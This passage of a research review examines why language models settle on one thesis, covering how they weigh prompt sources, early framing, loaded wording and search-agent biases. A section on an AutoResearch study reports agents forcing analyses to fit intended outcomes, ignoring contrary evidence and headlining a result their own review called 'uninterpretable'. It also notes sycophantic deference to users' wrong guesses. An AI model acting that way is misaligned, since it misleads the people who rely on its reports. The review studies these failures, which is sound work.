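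Kim and colleagues suggest that post-training also favours safe, broadly acceptable answers, which would push models towards general and hedged reasons. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) provides some evidence for this from political questions. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. The paper says this may reflect developers' efforts to make models politically neutral. A targeted compromise on bus fares would suit such training because it concedes something to each side. However, most answers were still not neutral after tuning, and giving a neutral answer to a political question is different from repeating one line of argument.

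Post-training can also make a model less cautious. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model on moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the ones it judged best. Its answers became more decisive and used "must" and "should" more often. On a separate set of everyday advice questions, indirect answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

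This training changed the model's tone without committing it to one school of ethics. Kantian vocabulary even became less common when the prompt asked for a Kantian argument. But every training prompt assigned one of five ethical theories, so the model never had to choose a theory and had little opportunity to converge on one. The experiment shows that rewarding good argument can standardise how a model argues, but it provides weaker evidence about whether the reward would also standardise the model's conclusions on open questions.

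### Character and arguments

Developers also train assistants to have a consistent character and set of values. This might make their arguments more consistent too, since someone who values compromise will often recommend one. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. A base model can write as any of the many kinds of people in its training text. After post-training, a model asked to write as someone else may instead write as an assistant imitating that person, so the assistant's character shapes every viewpoint. The paper also offers a simpler explanation, that post-training reduces variety without character playing any role, and does not decide between the two.

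No published experiment appears to have compared a model's arguments on contested questions before and after training on its character alone. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes the nearest test, which concerns values. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of six cultural contrasts, such as individualism against collectivism. Each training question described an everyday decision and offered two reasonable actions, one for each side. The researchers left all questions about work and family out of the training.

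With supervised fine-tuning on narrow examples of a value, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions, including questions about work and family, topics the training had never covered. The preference also spread to answers in the models' own words, although training had used only multiple choice.

The models also became harder to steer. Dierking and colleagues described the opposite side in the prompt and told the models to answer accordingly, even if they would otherwise recommend something else. The models followed these instructions well at first, but less and less as training continued or as the penalty for departing from the starting model weakened. In most failures, they could no longer identify which action matched the requested side. They recognised the right action but refused to follow the instruction in only a small share of failures. Further training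 only on recognising the right action restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the default.

A strong default that persists despite the prompt is close to framework lock, but the experiment used deliberately one-sided training, whereas developers usually combine many objectives. It also measured which side the models took rather than the reasons they gave. Some versions that no longer chose the opposing action in multiple choice could still argue for it in their own words, until further training weakened that ability too. The prompts also stated which side to take, whereas a model given a source packet has to work out which thesis the evidence supports.

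## How a model weighs the sources in its prompt

A narrow prior produces framework lock only if the sources in the prompt don't change it. Bayes' rule specifies how far evidence should change a conclusion, so it is a standard for judging how models use their sources.

### Bayes' rule with a weight on the evidence

The rule is simplest with two theses, A and B, and with probabilities expressed as odds. A 90% probability of A means odds of 9 to 1. Each source has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding that evidence if A is true, divided by the probability of finding it if B is true. A reader who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of every independent source. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and a weight *w* then describes readers who give the sources too much or too little influence:

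ln [P(A | S) / P(B | S)] = ln [P(A) / P(B)] + w × Σᵢ ln [P(sᵢ | A) / P(sᵢ | B)]

S is the whole packet and sᵢ is one source in it. A weight of 1 gives Bayes' rule. A reader with a weight below 1 underuses the evidence, and one with a weight above 1 overreacts to it.

Suppose that a model's prior gives thesis A a 90% probability and that three independent sources each favour thesis B by 3 to 1. If the model gives the sources full weight, the odds of A against B fall from 9:1 to 9:27, and A's probability drops to 25%. At a weight of 0.3, the sources together favour B by only 27^0.3, or about 2.7, to 1, and A's probability falls only to 77%. The table compares this prior with a less one-sided one.

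| Weight on the evidence | A after three sources, from a prior of 90% | A after three sources, from a prior of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 36% |
| 1 | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% |

The low weight keeps A ahead only when the prior is strong. If A starts at 90% probability, B moves ahead after three sources at full weight, but only after seven at a weight of 0.3.

This arithmetic holds only if the sources are independent. If three articles all repeat one consultant's report, they count as one source, and a careful reader would lower the probability of A only to 75%. A reader who underuses three independent sources ends at nearly the same figure, 77%, so the final probability alone can't show whether a reader gave the sources too little weight.

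The formula describes a model's behaviour, not its internal workings. It also separates two possible faults. A model can misjudge how strongly a source favours a thesis, or it can judge this correctly but give the source too little influence.

### Text that contradicts stored knowledge

The simplest experiments give a model a statement that contradicts a fact it learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, did this with 450 questions, such as who directed a film. Each prompt began with one confident false sentence, followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

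If anything, these models accepted claims too readily, since a single unsupported sentence should not overturn a well-known fact. But they may have treated the sentence as a premise, in which case the result measures how well they cooperate with the user more than what they would conclude from evidence.

The models gave the false answer less often when they had already answered the question themselves. Jeripity Venkata asked each question first, then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed, and asked again. Claude now gave the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Well-known facts were the hardest to override. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the best-known ones. Bayes' rule also predicts that a stronger prior takes more evidence to overturn, but it doesn't explain why stating the prior should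 strengthen it.

The task also matters. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they still followed the false sentence in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found errors in both directions. They identified what each model believed about a question, then wrote passages that supported the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

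When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from a passage, it was about 31 percentage points less accurate with absurd passages than with supporting ones. When it had to answer only from its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with a supporting passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. Stored knowledge and supplied text each influenced answers that should have relied only on the other. A technique that simply makes a model favour its context, such as a modified decoding method, would therefore help with some tasks and harm others.

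Source packets usually contain conflicting documents, and a model's prior may have more influence when they do. Sun and colleagues review earlier studies in which models gave more weight to evidence consistent with their priors. In one, a model was more likely to keep a wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the supplied text, even as a distraction. The council's packet almost certainly contains some support for a targeted compromise, which a model already biased toward that compromise could cite.

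Longer prompts do not necessarily make this worse. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 experiment in which models read 50 to 100 passages and fell back on memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time. But most of those passages supported the same answer, and the models were much older than current ones. The result suggests that a lot of agreeing evidence can override a model's prior, but it is less informative about long prompts with evidence on both sides.

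Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that settle such conflicts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work on attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Some heads promote the memorised answer and others promote the answer in the prompt, but they can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The weight in the formula is therefore unlikely to correspond to one fixed setting inside the model.

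### Evidence that models see but do not use

The documents in a packet usually need interpretation, unlike a contradicted fact. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) studied how models interpret evidence about simulated organisms with 20 genes each in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*. A hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, gave each organism abnormal traits. The models ran experiments by raising, lowering or blocking gene activity, then named the fault and proposed a treatment. The researchers had invented the genes, so the models had no stored knowledge about them that could conflict with the evidence.

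Claude Opus 4.6 successfully treated all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis because changing one gene may compensate for a fault in another.

In 43 of the study's 60 organisms, the symptoms initially fitted at least one wrong fault that an available experiment could rule out. The model ran such an experiment before giving its diagnosis in 91% of sessions on these organisms, but only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. The models had time to use the evidence, since they ran a median of 16 further experiments after first obtaining it. In one session, three results counted against a gene called G008, but the model named it as the cause 14 experiments later.

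The 30% somewhat overstates the failure, since a result that rules out one wrong fault can leave others standing. The models also chose their own experiments, unlike a model that receives a fixed packet. Gogleva and colleagues removed both complications by giving seven models the same written records, with a median of 22 experiments each, and varying how much help came with them:

- With two candidate faults and the result that each one predicted for every experiment, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time.
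- With the two faults but no predictions, they were right 51% to 74% of the time. Guessing between the two would give 50%.
- With the record alone, they were right 37% to 77% of the time.

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it, as long as they had each explanation's predictions. They struggled to work out those predictions themselves. In the formula, this is a problem with estimating the likelihood ratios, which is a different fault from a low weight. The same difficulty could arise with the council's packet, since a ridership count favours one thesis over another only if the two theses predict different counts.

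The models also read too much into weak evidence. When two faults predicted nearly the same result, so that the experiment favoured neither, the models recognised this in only 30% to 53% of cases. They usually chose whichever prediction was numerically closer to the actual result. All seven models belong to earlier generations, so current ones may do better at both tasks.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found the other fault, in which a model judges a source correctly but makes little use of that judgement. Their test used two sources that contradicted each other, one of which had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model in separate prompts which source had the better record and which claim to accept, then swapped the two records and asked again. A source that is right seven times in eight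 gives odds of 7 to 1 in favour of its claim, and one that is right half the time gives even odds, so on a simple reading the swap should reverse the model's choice.

| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Change in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
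| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

Zhang and colleagues do not treat either choice as correct, because nothing in the scenario settles the dispute. Still, every model in the table could identify the more reliable source, so the models that ignored the swap did not do so because they missed the difference in reliability. Those models did respond to other evidence. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70.2 points depending on whether the reports came from independent observations. Some also responded to features that should not matter. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 43.7 points when the same reports appeared in a different order.

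The researchers then added text, but no new evidence, to the prompts of three Qwen models. Restating the facts about each source in plain prose raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Grouping the same facts by source in a ledger had no clear further effect. Adding a rule for weighing the evidence raised the effect of the swap by another 39.2 and 47.2 points, respectively, to about 65 in both models. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters hardly responded to the sources' records in any condition.

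Tidying the source packet may therefore do little for a model that already understands its sources. The experiment also suggests that a low weight is not permanent, at least in these two models. However, the rule told the models how to use the kind of evidence that the test measured, so the gain partly reflects their ability to follow instructions.

### The order of the evidence and the size of the response

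A document's position might matter more in a realistic setting. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with published results from biology. Models received up to 16 related findings and stated the probability of a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The researchers converted each change in probability into decibans, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten. A source that favours a thesis by 3 to 1 is worth 4.8 decibans.

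An experiment to isolate the effect of position placed one strong finding first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten whose other entries were neutral. Claude Opus 5 gave the finding 0.27 decibans less influence in first place than in the later positions, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear difference. Qwen3, answering without step-by-step reasoning, gave it 0.69 decibans more influence in first place. Around a probability of 50%, these differences are about 2 percentage points for Claude and 4 for Qwen3. Effects this small could not keep a thesis in place against three strong documents, but position may matter more with ten full reports, which are much harder to read than ten short findings.

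The same study provides evidence against the idea that models generally underuse their sources. Igoe and colleagues compared how much models changed the probabilities they gave to hypotheses with how often those hypotheses proved true. A slope of 1 would mean that the changes were the right size, and a lower slope means that they were too large. Every model had a slope below 1, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3 without reasoning had the lowest, at 0.13, so its changes were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified.

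Part of this overreaction is an artefact, because the researchers took only one answer from each model after each finding, and random differences between answers look like responses to the evidence. Large changes can also cancel out, so a model can react too strongly to individual documents and still finish close to its starting point. After all 16 findings, Claude Opus 5 had moved only 1.39 decibans towards the truth on average, equivalent to going from 50% to 58% and less than any other model. This modest movement was partly appropriate, since some of the hypotheses came with little relevant evidence.

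### Models that weigh evidence exactly

Some recent models make almost no errors when the prompt states how reliable the evidence is. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built 2,976 problems with exact answers for *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In each, a model estimated the probability that an unknown value was 1 rather than 0. The prompt supplied a prior of 25%, 50% or 75% and six reports, three from each of two sources. Every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt explained how much reports from the same source shared errors.

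Starting from even odds, three agreeing reports from one source justify an 86% probability that they are correct if their errors are independent, but only 65%, the same as a single report, if they always share the same error.

Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer on 2,974 of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 2,975. When the researchers replaced one report with a new one from the same source, both models changed their estimates by 1.00 times the correct amount. Neither model showed any sign of underweighting evidence, even with partly dependent reports that many people would find hard to combine.

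The smaller models in the study erred in opposite directions. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three agreeing reports as 2.9 independent ones even when they shared all their errors and were worth only one. GPT-6 Luna underused the evidence, giving it an average weight of 0.283, close to the 0.3 in the example above. In about 53% of its answers, Luna ignored the evidence and repeated the prior from the prompt, so the average combines those answers with others that did respond to the evidence.

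Both smaller models ran without step-by-step reasoning, while Opus and Sol used a little. This difference may explain some of the gap in accuracy, but a lack of reasoning alone cannot explain underuse of the evidence, because Haiku also ran without reasoning and overused the evidence.

Shao and colleagues also tested an instruction to count each source only once. When the reports had independent errors, Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' weighting rule strengthened a weak response, but a rule that is too simple for the evidence can worsen the judgement of a model that was already right.

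In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues proved that the effect of repeating one assertion in a prompt levels off in a common type of language model. The level depends on the question, so repetition changes some answers but can never change others. Their experiments with six small models showed the same plateau.

### Retrieved sources and the range of claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that sources influence longer texts. The researchers asked 27 models to write about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and historical events in 12 countries, using 200 different requests per topic. Another model broke the responses into 70 million claims. The researchers grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated the effective number of distinct claims per topic.

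Models working from memory produced an effective 940 claims per topic on average. Supplying paragraphs from web search results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, raised the figure by about 656, or 70%. The gain was larger for countries with more varied search results, with a correlation of 0.73. This is good evidence that the models used the supplied content and did not just repeat what they already knew. The web pages still contained a wider range of claims than any model's responses.

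A model's output can contain a wider range of claims without a wider range of theses, because each new figure that a locked model quotes in support of its usual conclusion counts as another claim. Wright and colleagues' result shows that models do not ignore their sources altogether, but it does not rule out framework lock.

### Equal estimates with different amounts of evidence behind them

Two models, or one model given the same evidence in two forms, can agree now but respond differently to the next document. For example, one head in 2 coin tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a 50% chance of heads. If every possible bias of the coin was equally likely at the start, one more head raises the estimate to 60% after the 2 tosses but only to 51% after the 40. Li, Wu and colleagues used this idea in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) to measure how firmly language models hold their estimates.

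Nine open-weight models received either a written sequence of coin tosses or a summary of the totals, followed by 16 new tosses. The size of the change in each model's estimate indicates how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to it. For an ideal reader, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones in either form. For these models, they were worth between 20 and 53 as a sequence and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

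In five of the six models that the researchers could examine in most detail, a sequence and a summary that had led to the same estimate led to different estimates after the same new tosses. Four of the models changed their estimate more after a summary, and one changed it more after a sequence. The weight of a summary also depended on the wording of the question. For the largest model, a summary of 64 tosses carried the weight of 25 tosses when the question was about the next toss and 9 when it was about the next hundred.

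Li and colleagues propose that the models retain an answer but keep no running count of the evidence behind it, and estimate the evidence again from the text each time. Their results with reasoning support this. When three of the models wrote out the totals before answering, 64 tosses had the influence of 58 to 67, whether the prompt gave a summary or the full sequence. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon came close to 64 with both, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary about 55% to 73% of the influence of the full sequence.

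The log-odds formula cannot represent this difference, because with two fixed theses the current odds contain everything that matters for the next update. But many questions in a policy essay are matters of degree, such as how many more people would ride free buses. If one model gets a one-sentence summary of a survey and another gets the full results, they might make the same forecast but differ in how readily they revise it when a new trial contradicts it.

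### Why an essay may differ from a numerical task

Shao and colleagues' prompts contained every number the calculation required. An essay writer has to estimate such numbers by judging, for example, how reliable the drivers' union is, whether two economists relied on the same data, and how surprising the trial's results would be under each thesis. Gogleva and colleagues found that models struggled to work out what each explanation predicted, and essays depend heavily on that step.

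In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact degree of shared error with a verbal description, such as a user might supply. Opus and Sol had matched the exact answer in all 998 problems when given the number, but with the description they matched it in only 32% and 44%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the exact answer relied on figures that the models no longer had. Both models still adjusted for shared errors in the right direction, though less precisely.

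The prior also has a different origin. In the numerical problems, it was a number in the prompt and could be inspected as easily as the evidence. On a contested question, it comes from training and may be inconsistent. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between stored knowledge and the prompt from conflicts within stored knowledge, which arise when the training text contradicts itself. Training text about bus fares contains arguments on every side. That might make a model easier to persuade about fares than about who directed a film, or it might give the model a ready objection to any document in the packet.

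Some theses also depend on value judgments that no document can settle. Ridership figures help predict whether free buses would be crowded, but they are much less relevant to whether a city owes its residents free transport. If two theses differ mainly in their value judgments, most documents have likelihood ratios near 1, and a reader who gives the evidence full weight will still keep the original conclusion.

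Finally, an essay usually defends one thesis, so it may not show a shift in confidence that a numerical answer would. Suppose a model gives thesis A a probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1), and the packet as a whole favours thesis B by 6 to 1. If the model gives the packet full weight, the odds for A fall to 9 to 6, or 60%. If it then defends whichever thesis it considers more probable, it will argue for A in every run, just as it would if it had ignored the packet. The packet's effect would show only in how firmly the essay argues for A, or in what happens when one more document supports B.

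## How an early framing decides the conclusion

A model can understand every document in its packet and still write an essay that its own first paragraph has decided. Because each token depends on the text before it, a thesis near the top becomes part of the context for everything below it. Splitting an essay's probability after the opening gives two factors:

p(essay | prompt) = p(opening | prompt) × p(rest | opening, prompt)

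Suppose the council's essay opens with the claim that the city should improve its buses before it cuts fares. Most of the likely continuations now support that claim. The free-travel trial could have served as evidence that lower fares attract new riders, but in this essay it becomes evidence that the buses would be overcrowded. A model writing a single draft can't replace the first paragraph, as a human writer with second thoughts could.

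Early commitment means settling on a thesis at the start of a run and fitting later evidence to it. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, a small example of this, models accepted a false sentence less often after they had answered the question themselves.

### Sixty runs against forty

Suppose that a model opens with thesis A in 60% of runs and thesis B in the rest, and never revises its choice. Out of a hundred essays, about 60 will argue for A and 40 for B. The model may dismiss every document that opposes its thesis in each run, yet the entropy of the theses across runs is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two theses. The model could therefore seem stubborn to an official who read one essay and inconsistent to one who read all hundred.

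Revision changes how many essays defend A. If 60% of runs open with A and 40% with B, and runs switch from A to B with probability r and from B to A with probability s, the share of essays that end with A is 0.6(1 − r) + 0.4s. When the documents support B, and half of the runs that opened with A switch to B while none switch the other way, only 30% of the essays defend A. Without revision, 98 essays in 100 will defend A only if about 98% of runs open with A. Early commitment therefore explains why evidence fails to change a run's thesis, but getting the same thesis across all runs also requires a narrow prior or a prompt that fixes the opening.

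A model with a source packet in its prompt processes the documents before it writes anything, so even a model that commits early can follow its sources if they influence the opening. An agent that gathers its own sources has read none of them when it writes its first search query, so that query can depend only on the prompt and its prior.

### Whether the written reasoning decides the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This should weaken early commitment if the reasoning determines the answer, but not if the model has already settled on an answer and writes reasoning to fit it. A direct test would be to make the model answer before it reasons, then compare that answer with the one it gives afterward. Another would be to change something in the prompt that alters the answer, then check whether the change appears in the reasoning.

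*From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Wan, Jia and Li as evidence that a model's prior belief skews the reasoning it writes, as early commitment to a conclusion would predict. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Li, Krishnan and Padman on reasoning models under adversarial pressure, in which the chain of reasoning stays intact but the answer changes. This suggests a different fault, since the model has not held on to its first conclusion.

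*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on longer tasks. Each attempted 100 research tasks built from published papers, including the literature search, the experiments, the report and a final self-review. Another AI agent then read the logs, code and reports of all 800 runs and labelled them using a list of 45 failure patterns. It found that the tested agent forced the design or analysis to fit an intended outcome in 39.2% of runs. In 60.8%, the tested agent noted contrary evidence but ignored it in its conclusions, and in 82.5%, it delivered the report without fixing a serious flaw it had found in its own work.

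In one run, an agent reported that a simple model forecast a building's heating and cooling load with 22.4% less error than a neural network. The neural network had barely trained, and its predictions were hardly better than always guessing the average. The agent wrote in its own review that the headline finding was "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

One of the 45 patterns is called "Frame-Lock & Tunnel Vision", defined as getting stuck in a narrow set of hypotheses. In Fei and colleagues' example, Qwen3.7-max read a paper on diagnosing battery wear and acknowledged that its method worked, but then chose a different question, about how operating conditions affect three kinds of wear. When the results refuted its hypothesis, it reinterpreted them within the same question and never returned to the original task. Although the name resembles framework lock,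 this pattern describes behaviour within a single run. Each combination attempted each task once, so nobody knows whether Qwen would have chosen that question again.

The percentages are probably too high. The judging agent had instructions to find 25 to 40 distinct problems in most runs and to look for flaws that an agent had named but not corrected. A checking program rejected analyses that listed too few problems. The judging agent's labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, some agents may have found their mistakes too late to fix them within the budget, and a failure to revise does not show that the conclusion came before the reasoning.

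### Wording that fixes the opening

A prompt's vocabulary alone can influence the opening. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote each question in two versions, each using one side's preferred terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". In a second experiment, the questions contained one side's premises, such as the claim that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. The models answered on a five-point scale or in free text, and three of the ten then scored the free-text answers on the same scale.

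On average, answers differed by 0.74 points between the two sets of terms and by 1.14 points between the two sets of premises, in the direction the wording favoured. The opposing premises appeared in separately written questions, so some of the 1.14-point difference may reflect agreement with the supplied claim rather than a different view of the policy. In free-text answers, changing only the terms moved the answer to the other side of the issue in 9.8% of question pairs for the seven open-weight models and 1.2% for the three closed ones. The open-weight figure ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% when a single judge model supplies the scores.

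Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also repeated every prompt five times. The table shows free-text results for six of the models. A prompt counts as inconsistent if its five answers fell on both sides of the neutral midpoint.

| Model | Shift from loaded terms (points) | Inconsistent prompts, terms | Shift from loaded premises (points) | Inconsistent prompts, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.4% | 1.18 | 1.3% |
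| GPT-6 Luna | 0.36 | 0.0% | 0.70 | 2.2% |
| Command A | 0.65 | 0.4% | 1.81 | 0.9% |
| Mistral Large | 0.80 | 0.4% | 2.21 | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.92 | 10.4% | 1.69 | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.27 | 6.5% | 1.02 | 17.4% |

Opposing premises moved Mistral Large's answers by more than half the width of the scale, but its repeated answers to the same prompt rarely changed sides. A user who leaves a loaded premise in the prompt could therefore get the same stance in run after run and attribute it to the model, when a differently worded question would have produced another stance just as reliably. The models were given no documents, so it is unclear how much of this effect would remain if they had sources.

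Instructions can set a frame more openly by telling a model what to look for. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models the same claims and candidate evidence, with instructions that emphasised either supporting or refuting evidence. (This is a different Kim from the one behind the argument collapse study.) In another test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the instructions emphasised one of these relations. The researchers report that such instructions changed both the judgments and the evidence that the models selected. To distinguish a push in one direction from general instability, they calculate:

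shift = p(answer c | instruction emphasising c) − p(answer c | neutral instruction)

If 30% of the council's essays reject free buses under a neutral instruction and 70% do so under an instruction to assess the financial risks, the shift is 40 percentage points. The official may regard the second instruction as neutral too. The three models had at most about 7 billion parameters and answered short questions with known answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about the size of the effect in essays by current models.

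### Which documents an agent reads

A research agent writes a query, looks at the results, opens some of the documents and repeats this until it decides it has read enough. An early lean could affect any of these steps. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied document choice and stopping separately across 4,800 runs. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each searched for medical studies on 200 review questions. Either the agent chose what to read or software picked documents at random, and either the agent decided when to stop or the search lasted ten rounds. The researchers ran each combination three times per question. Every study had a score between −1 and 1 for the direction of its result, and the researchers compared the average scores of the studies read.

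The agents' choice of documents shifted this average in a fairly repeatable way, while their choice of when to stop had a much less consistent effect. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for a perfectly repeatable effect and near 0 for one that varies at random, was about 0.68 for document choice and 0.10 for stopping. A bias that recurs across runs could contribute to framework lock, although a repeatable effect can still be small. The stopping comparison used randomly picked documents, so stopping early mostly meant a smaller random sample. Stopping might matter more when the agent also chooses the documents.

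The order of search results can skew which documents an agent reads and what it searches for next. Xiao and colleagues connected a public research agent to fixed collections of documents about 36 debatable claims, and listed either the supporting or the opposing documents first. After two selections, the average score of the documents read differed by 0.58 between the two orders, on a scale two points wide. Both searches in each pair began with the same query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 64% of pairs. The researchers set how strongly the order influenced each selection, so the 0.58 does not estimate the size of the effect on the open web.

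Their remedy estimates the average score of the whole collection from the few documents that the agent read. It first predicts a score for every document, then uses the agent's reading to correct the prediction:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σₜ (yₜ − mₜ) / (N pₜ sₜ)

m̄ is the average prediction for all N documents, and K is the maximum number of rounds. For the document read in round t, yₜ − mₜ is the prediction error, pₜ is the probability that the agent would choose it, and sₜ is the probability that the search would reach round t. In a collection of ten, the error for a document with a 5% chance of selection gets a weight of 2, and the error for one with a 40% chance gets a weight of 0.25. A final step moves the estimate towards the prediction, because a few documents that were unlikely to be chosen could otherwise distort it.

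With the public agent, the method reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23 and the effect of reversing the order from 0.58 to 0.07. But the predictions alone, with no input from the agent's reading, had an error of 0.24 and no order effect, so they account for most of the improvement. The method requires a fixed collection and a record of every selection probability. An auditor can use it to detect that the documents behind a report lean one way, but it does not change what the agent reads or concludes.

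Xiao and Yu tested whether order also changes the final answer. They built small invented worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents of about 18 words, so the models could not rely on memory. The first page of results listed one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Putting the document for the wrong answer ahead of the one for the right answer raised the share of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. The result for the tenth was uncertain because some responses were missing. When the models received all five relevant documents in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

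The second task was easier, however. The agents had only three steps, so an agent that searched once and opened both relevant documents had one source for each answer and no good reason to prefer either. In the paper's example, a model with all five documents could count three for one answer and two for the other.

The errors also arose at different points. Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the right document and in 43% of the runs where it did not. MiniMax M2.5 opened the document in most runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them.

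### A guess in the question

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu added a sentence to the question in which the user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows, in percentage points, how much this reduced accuracy and how much less often evidence for the right answer appeared in the search results or among the documents the agent opened.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Less often in the results | Less often opened | Where the bias arose |
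|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | Searching |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | Searching |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | Choosing what to open |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | Mostly after reading |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | After reading |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | After reading |

The guess had no detectable effect on the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The two GPT models may have lost accuracy partly because the search tool matched keywords, so a query that repeated the wrong name would return documents about it. The agents may also have deferred to the user, in which case the result is closer to sycophancy than to early commitment. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models generated their own first guess before searching.

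Xiao and Yu then tried adding two instructions, one to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis and the other to open at least one source for each candidate answer. The first instruction made Qwen3-Next open contrary evidence 22.5 points more often and raised its accuracy by 23.0 points. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points of accuracy while opening hardly any more contrary evidence. That gain exceeds the 21.2 points it had lost because of the guess, so the instruction probably improved how GLM-5 weighed conflicting documents in general. Making an agent read contrary evidence does not help much if its error arises after reading, and MiniMax became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened such evidence 7.0 points more often.

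### An agent's own search history

An agent's earlier steps stay in its context, where they can frame the later ones. Xiao and Yu gave agents a ready-made history of ten searches along a path that could not answer the question. Control histories contained ten unrelated searches of about the same length. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive path in 100% of runs without a history, 87% after the unrelated searches and 23.5% after the dead-end searches. Compared with the unrelated history, the dead-end history reduced switching by 4 to 17 percentage points in seven other models and had no effect on MiniMax. Describing the earlier work as another assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference.

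Zhang and colleagues did find that models were less likely to reject irrelevant search results when the conversation showed them running the search themselves. They collected 245 queries whose search results three annotators had all judged irrelevant, so the right response was to search again. In one condition, the conversation showed the model calling the search tool, and in the other, the same results appeared as outside reference material. Six general-purpose models correctly chose to search again 14 to 39 percentage points more often in the second condition, with GPT-4.1 rising from 20% to 59%. The bias arose after the search, when the models decided whether a page was worth opening.

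Part of the gap arises because the models were generally more willing to open pages when the search appeared to be their own. On 209 other queries with useful results, they correctly opened a page 95% to 100% of the time when the search appeared to be theirs, and 86% to 97% of the time when it did not. Still, GPT-4.1's average accuracy across the two kinds of query was higher when the search did not appear to be its own, at 72% compared with 59%.

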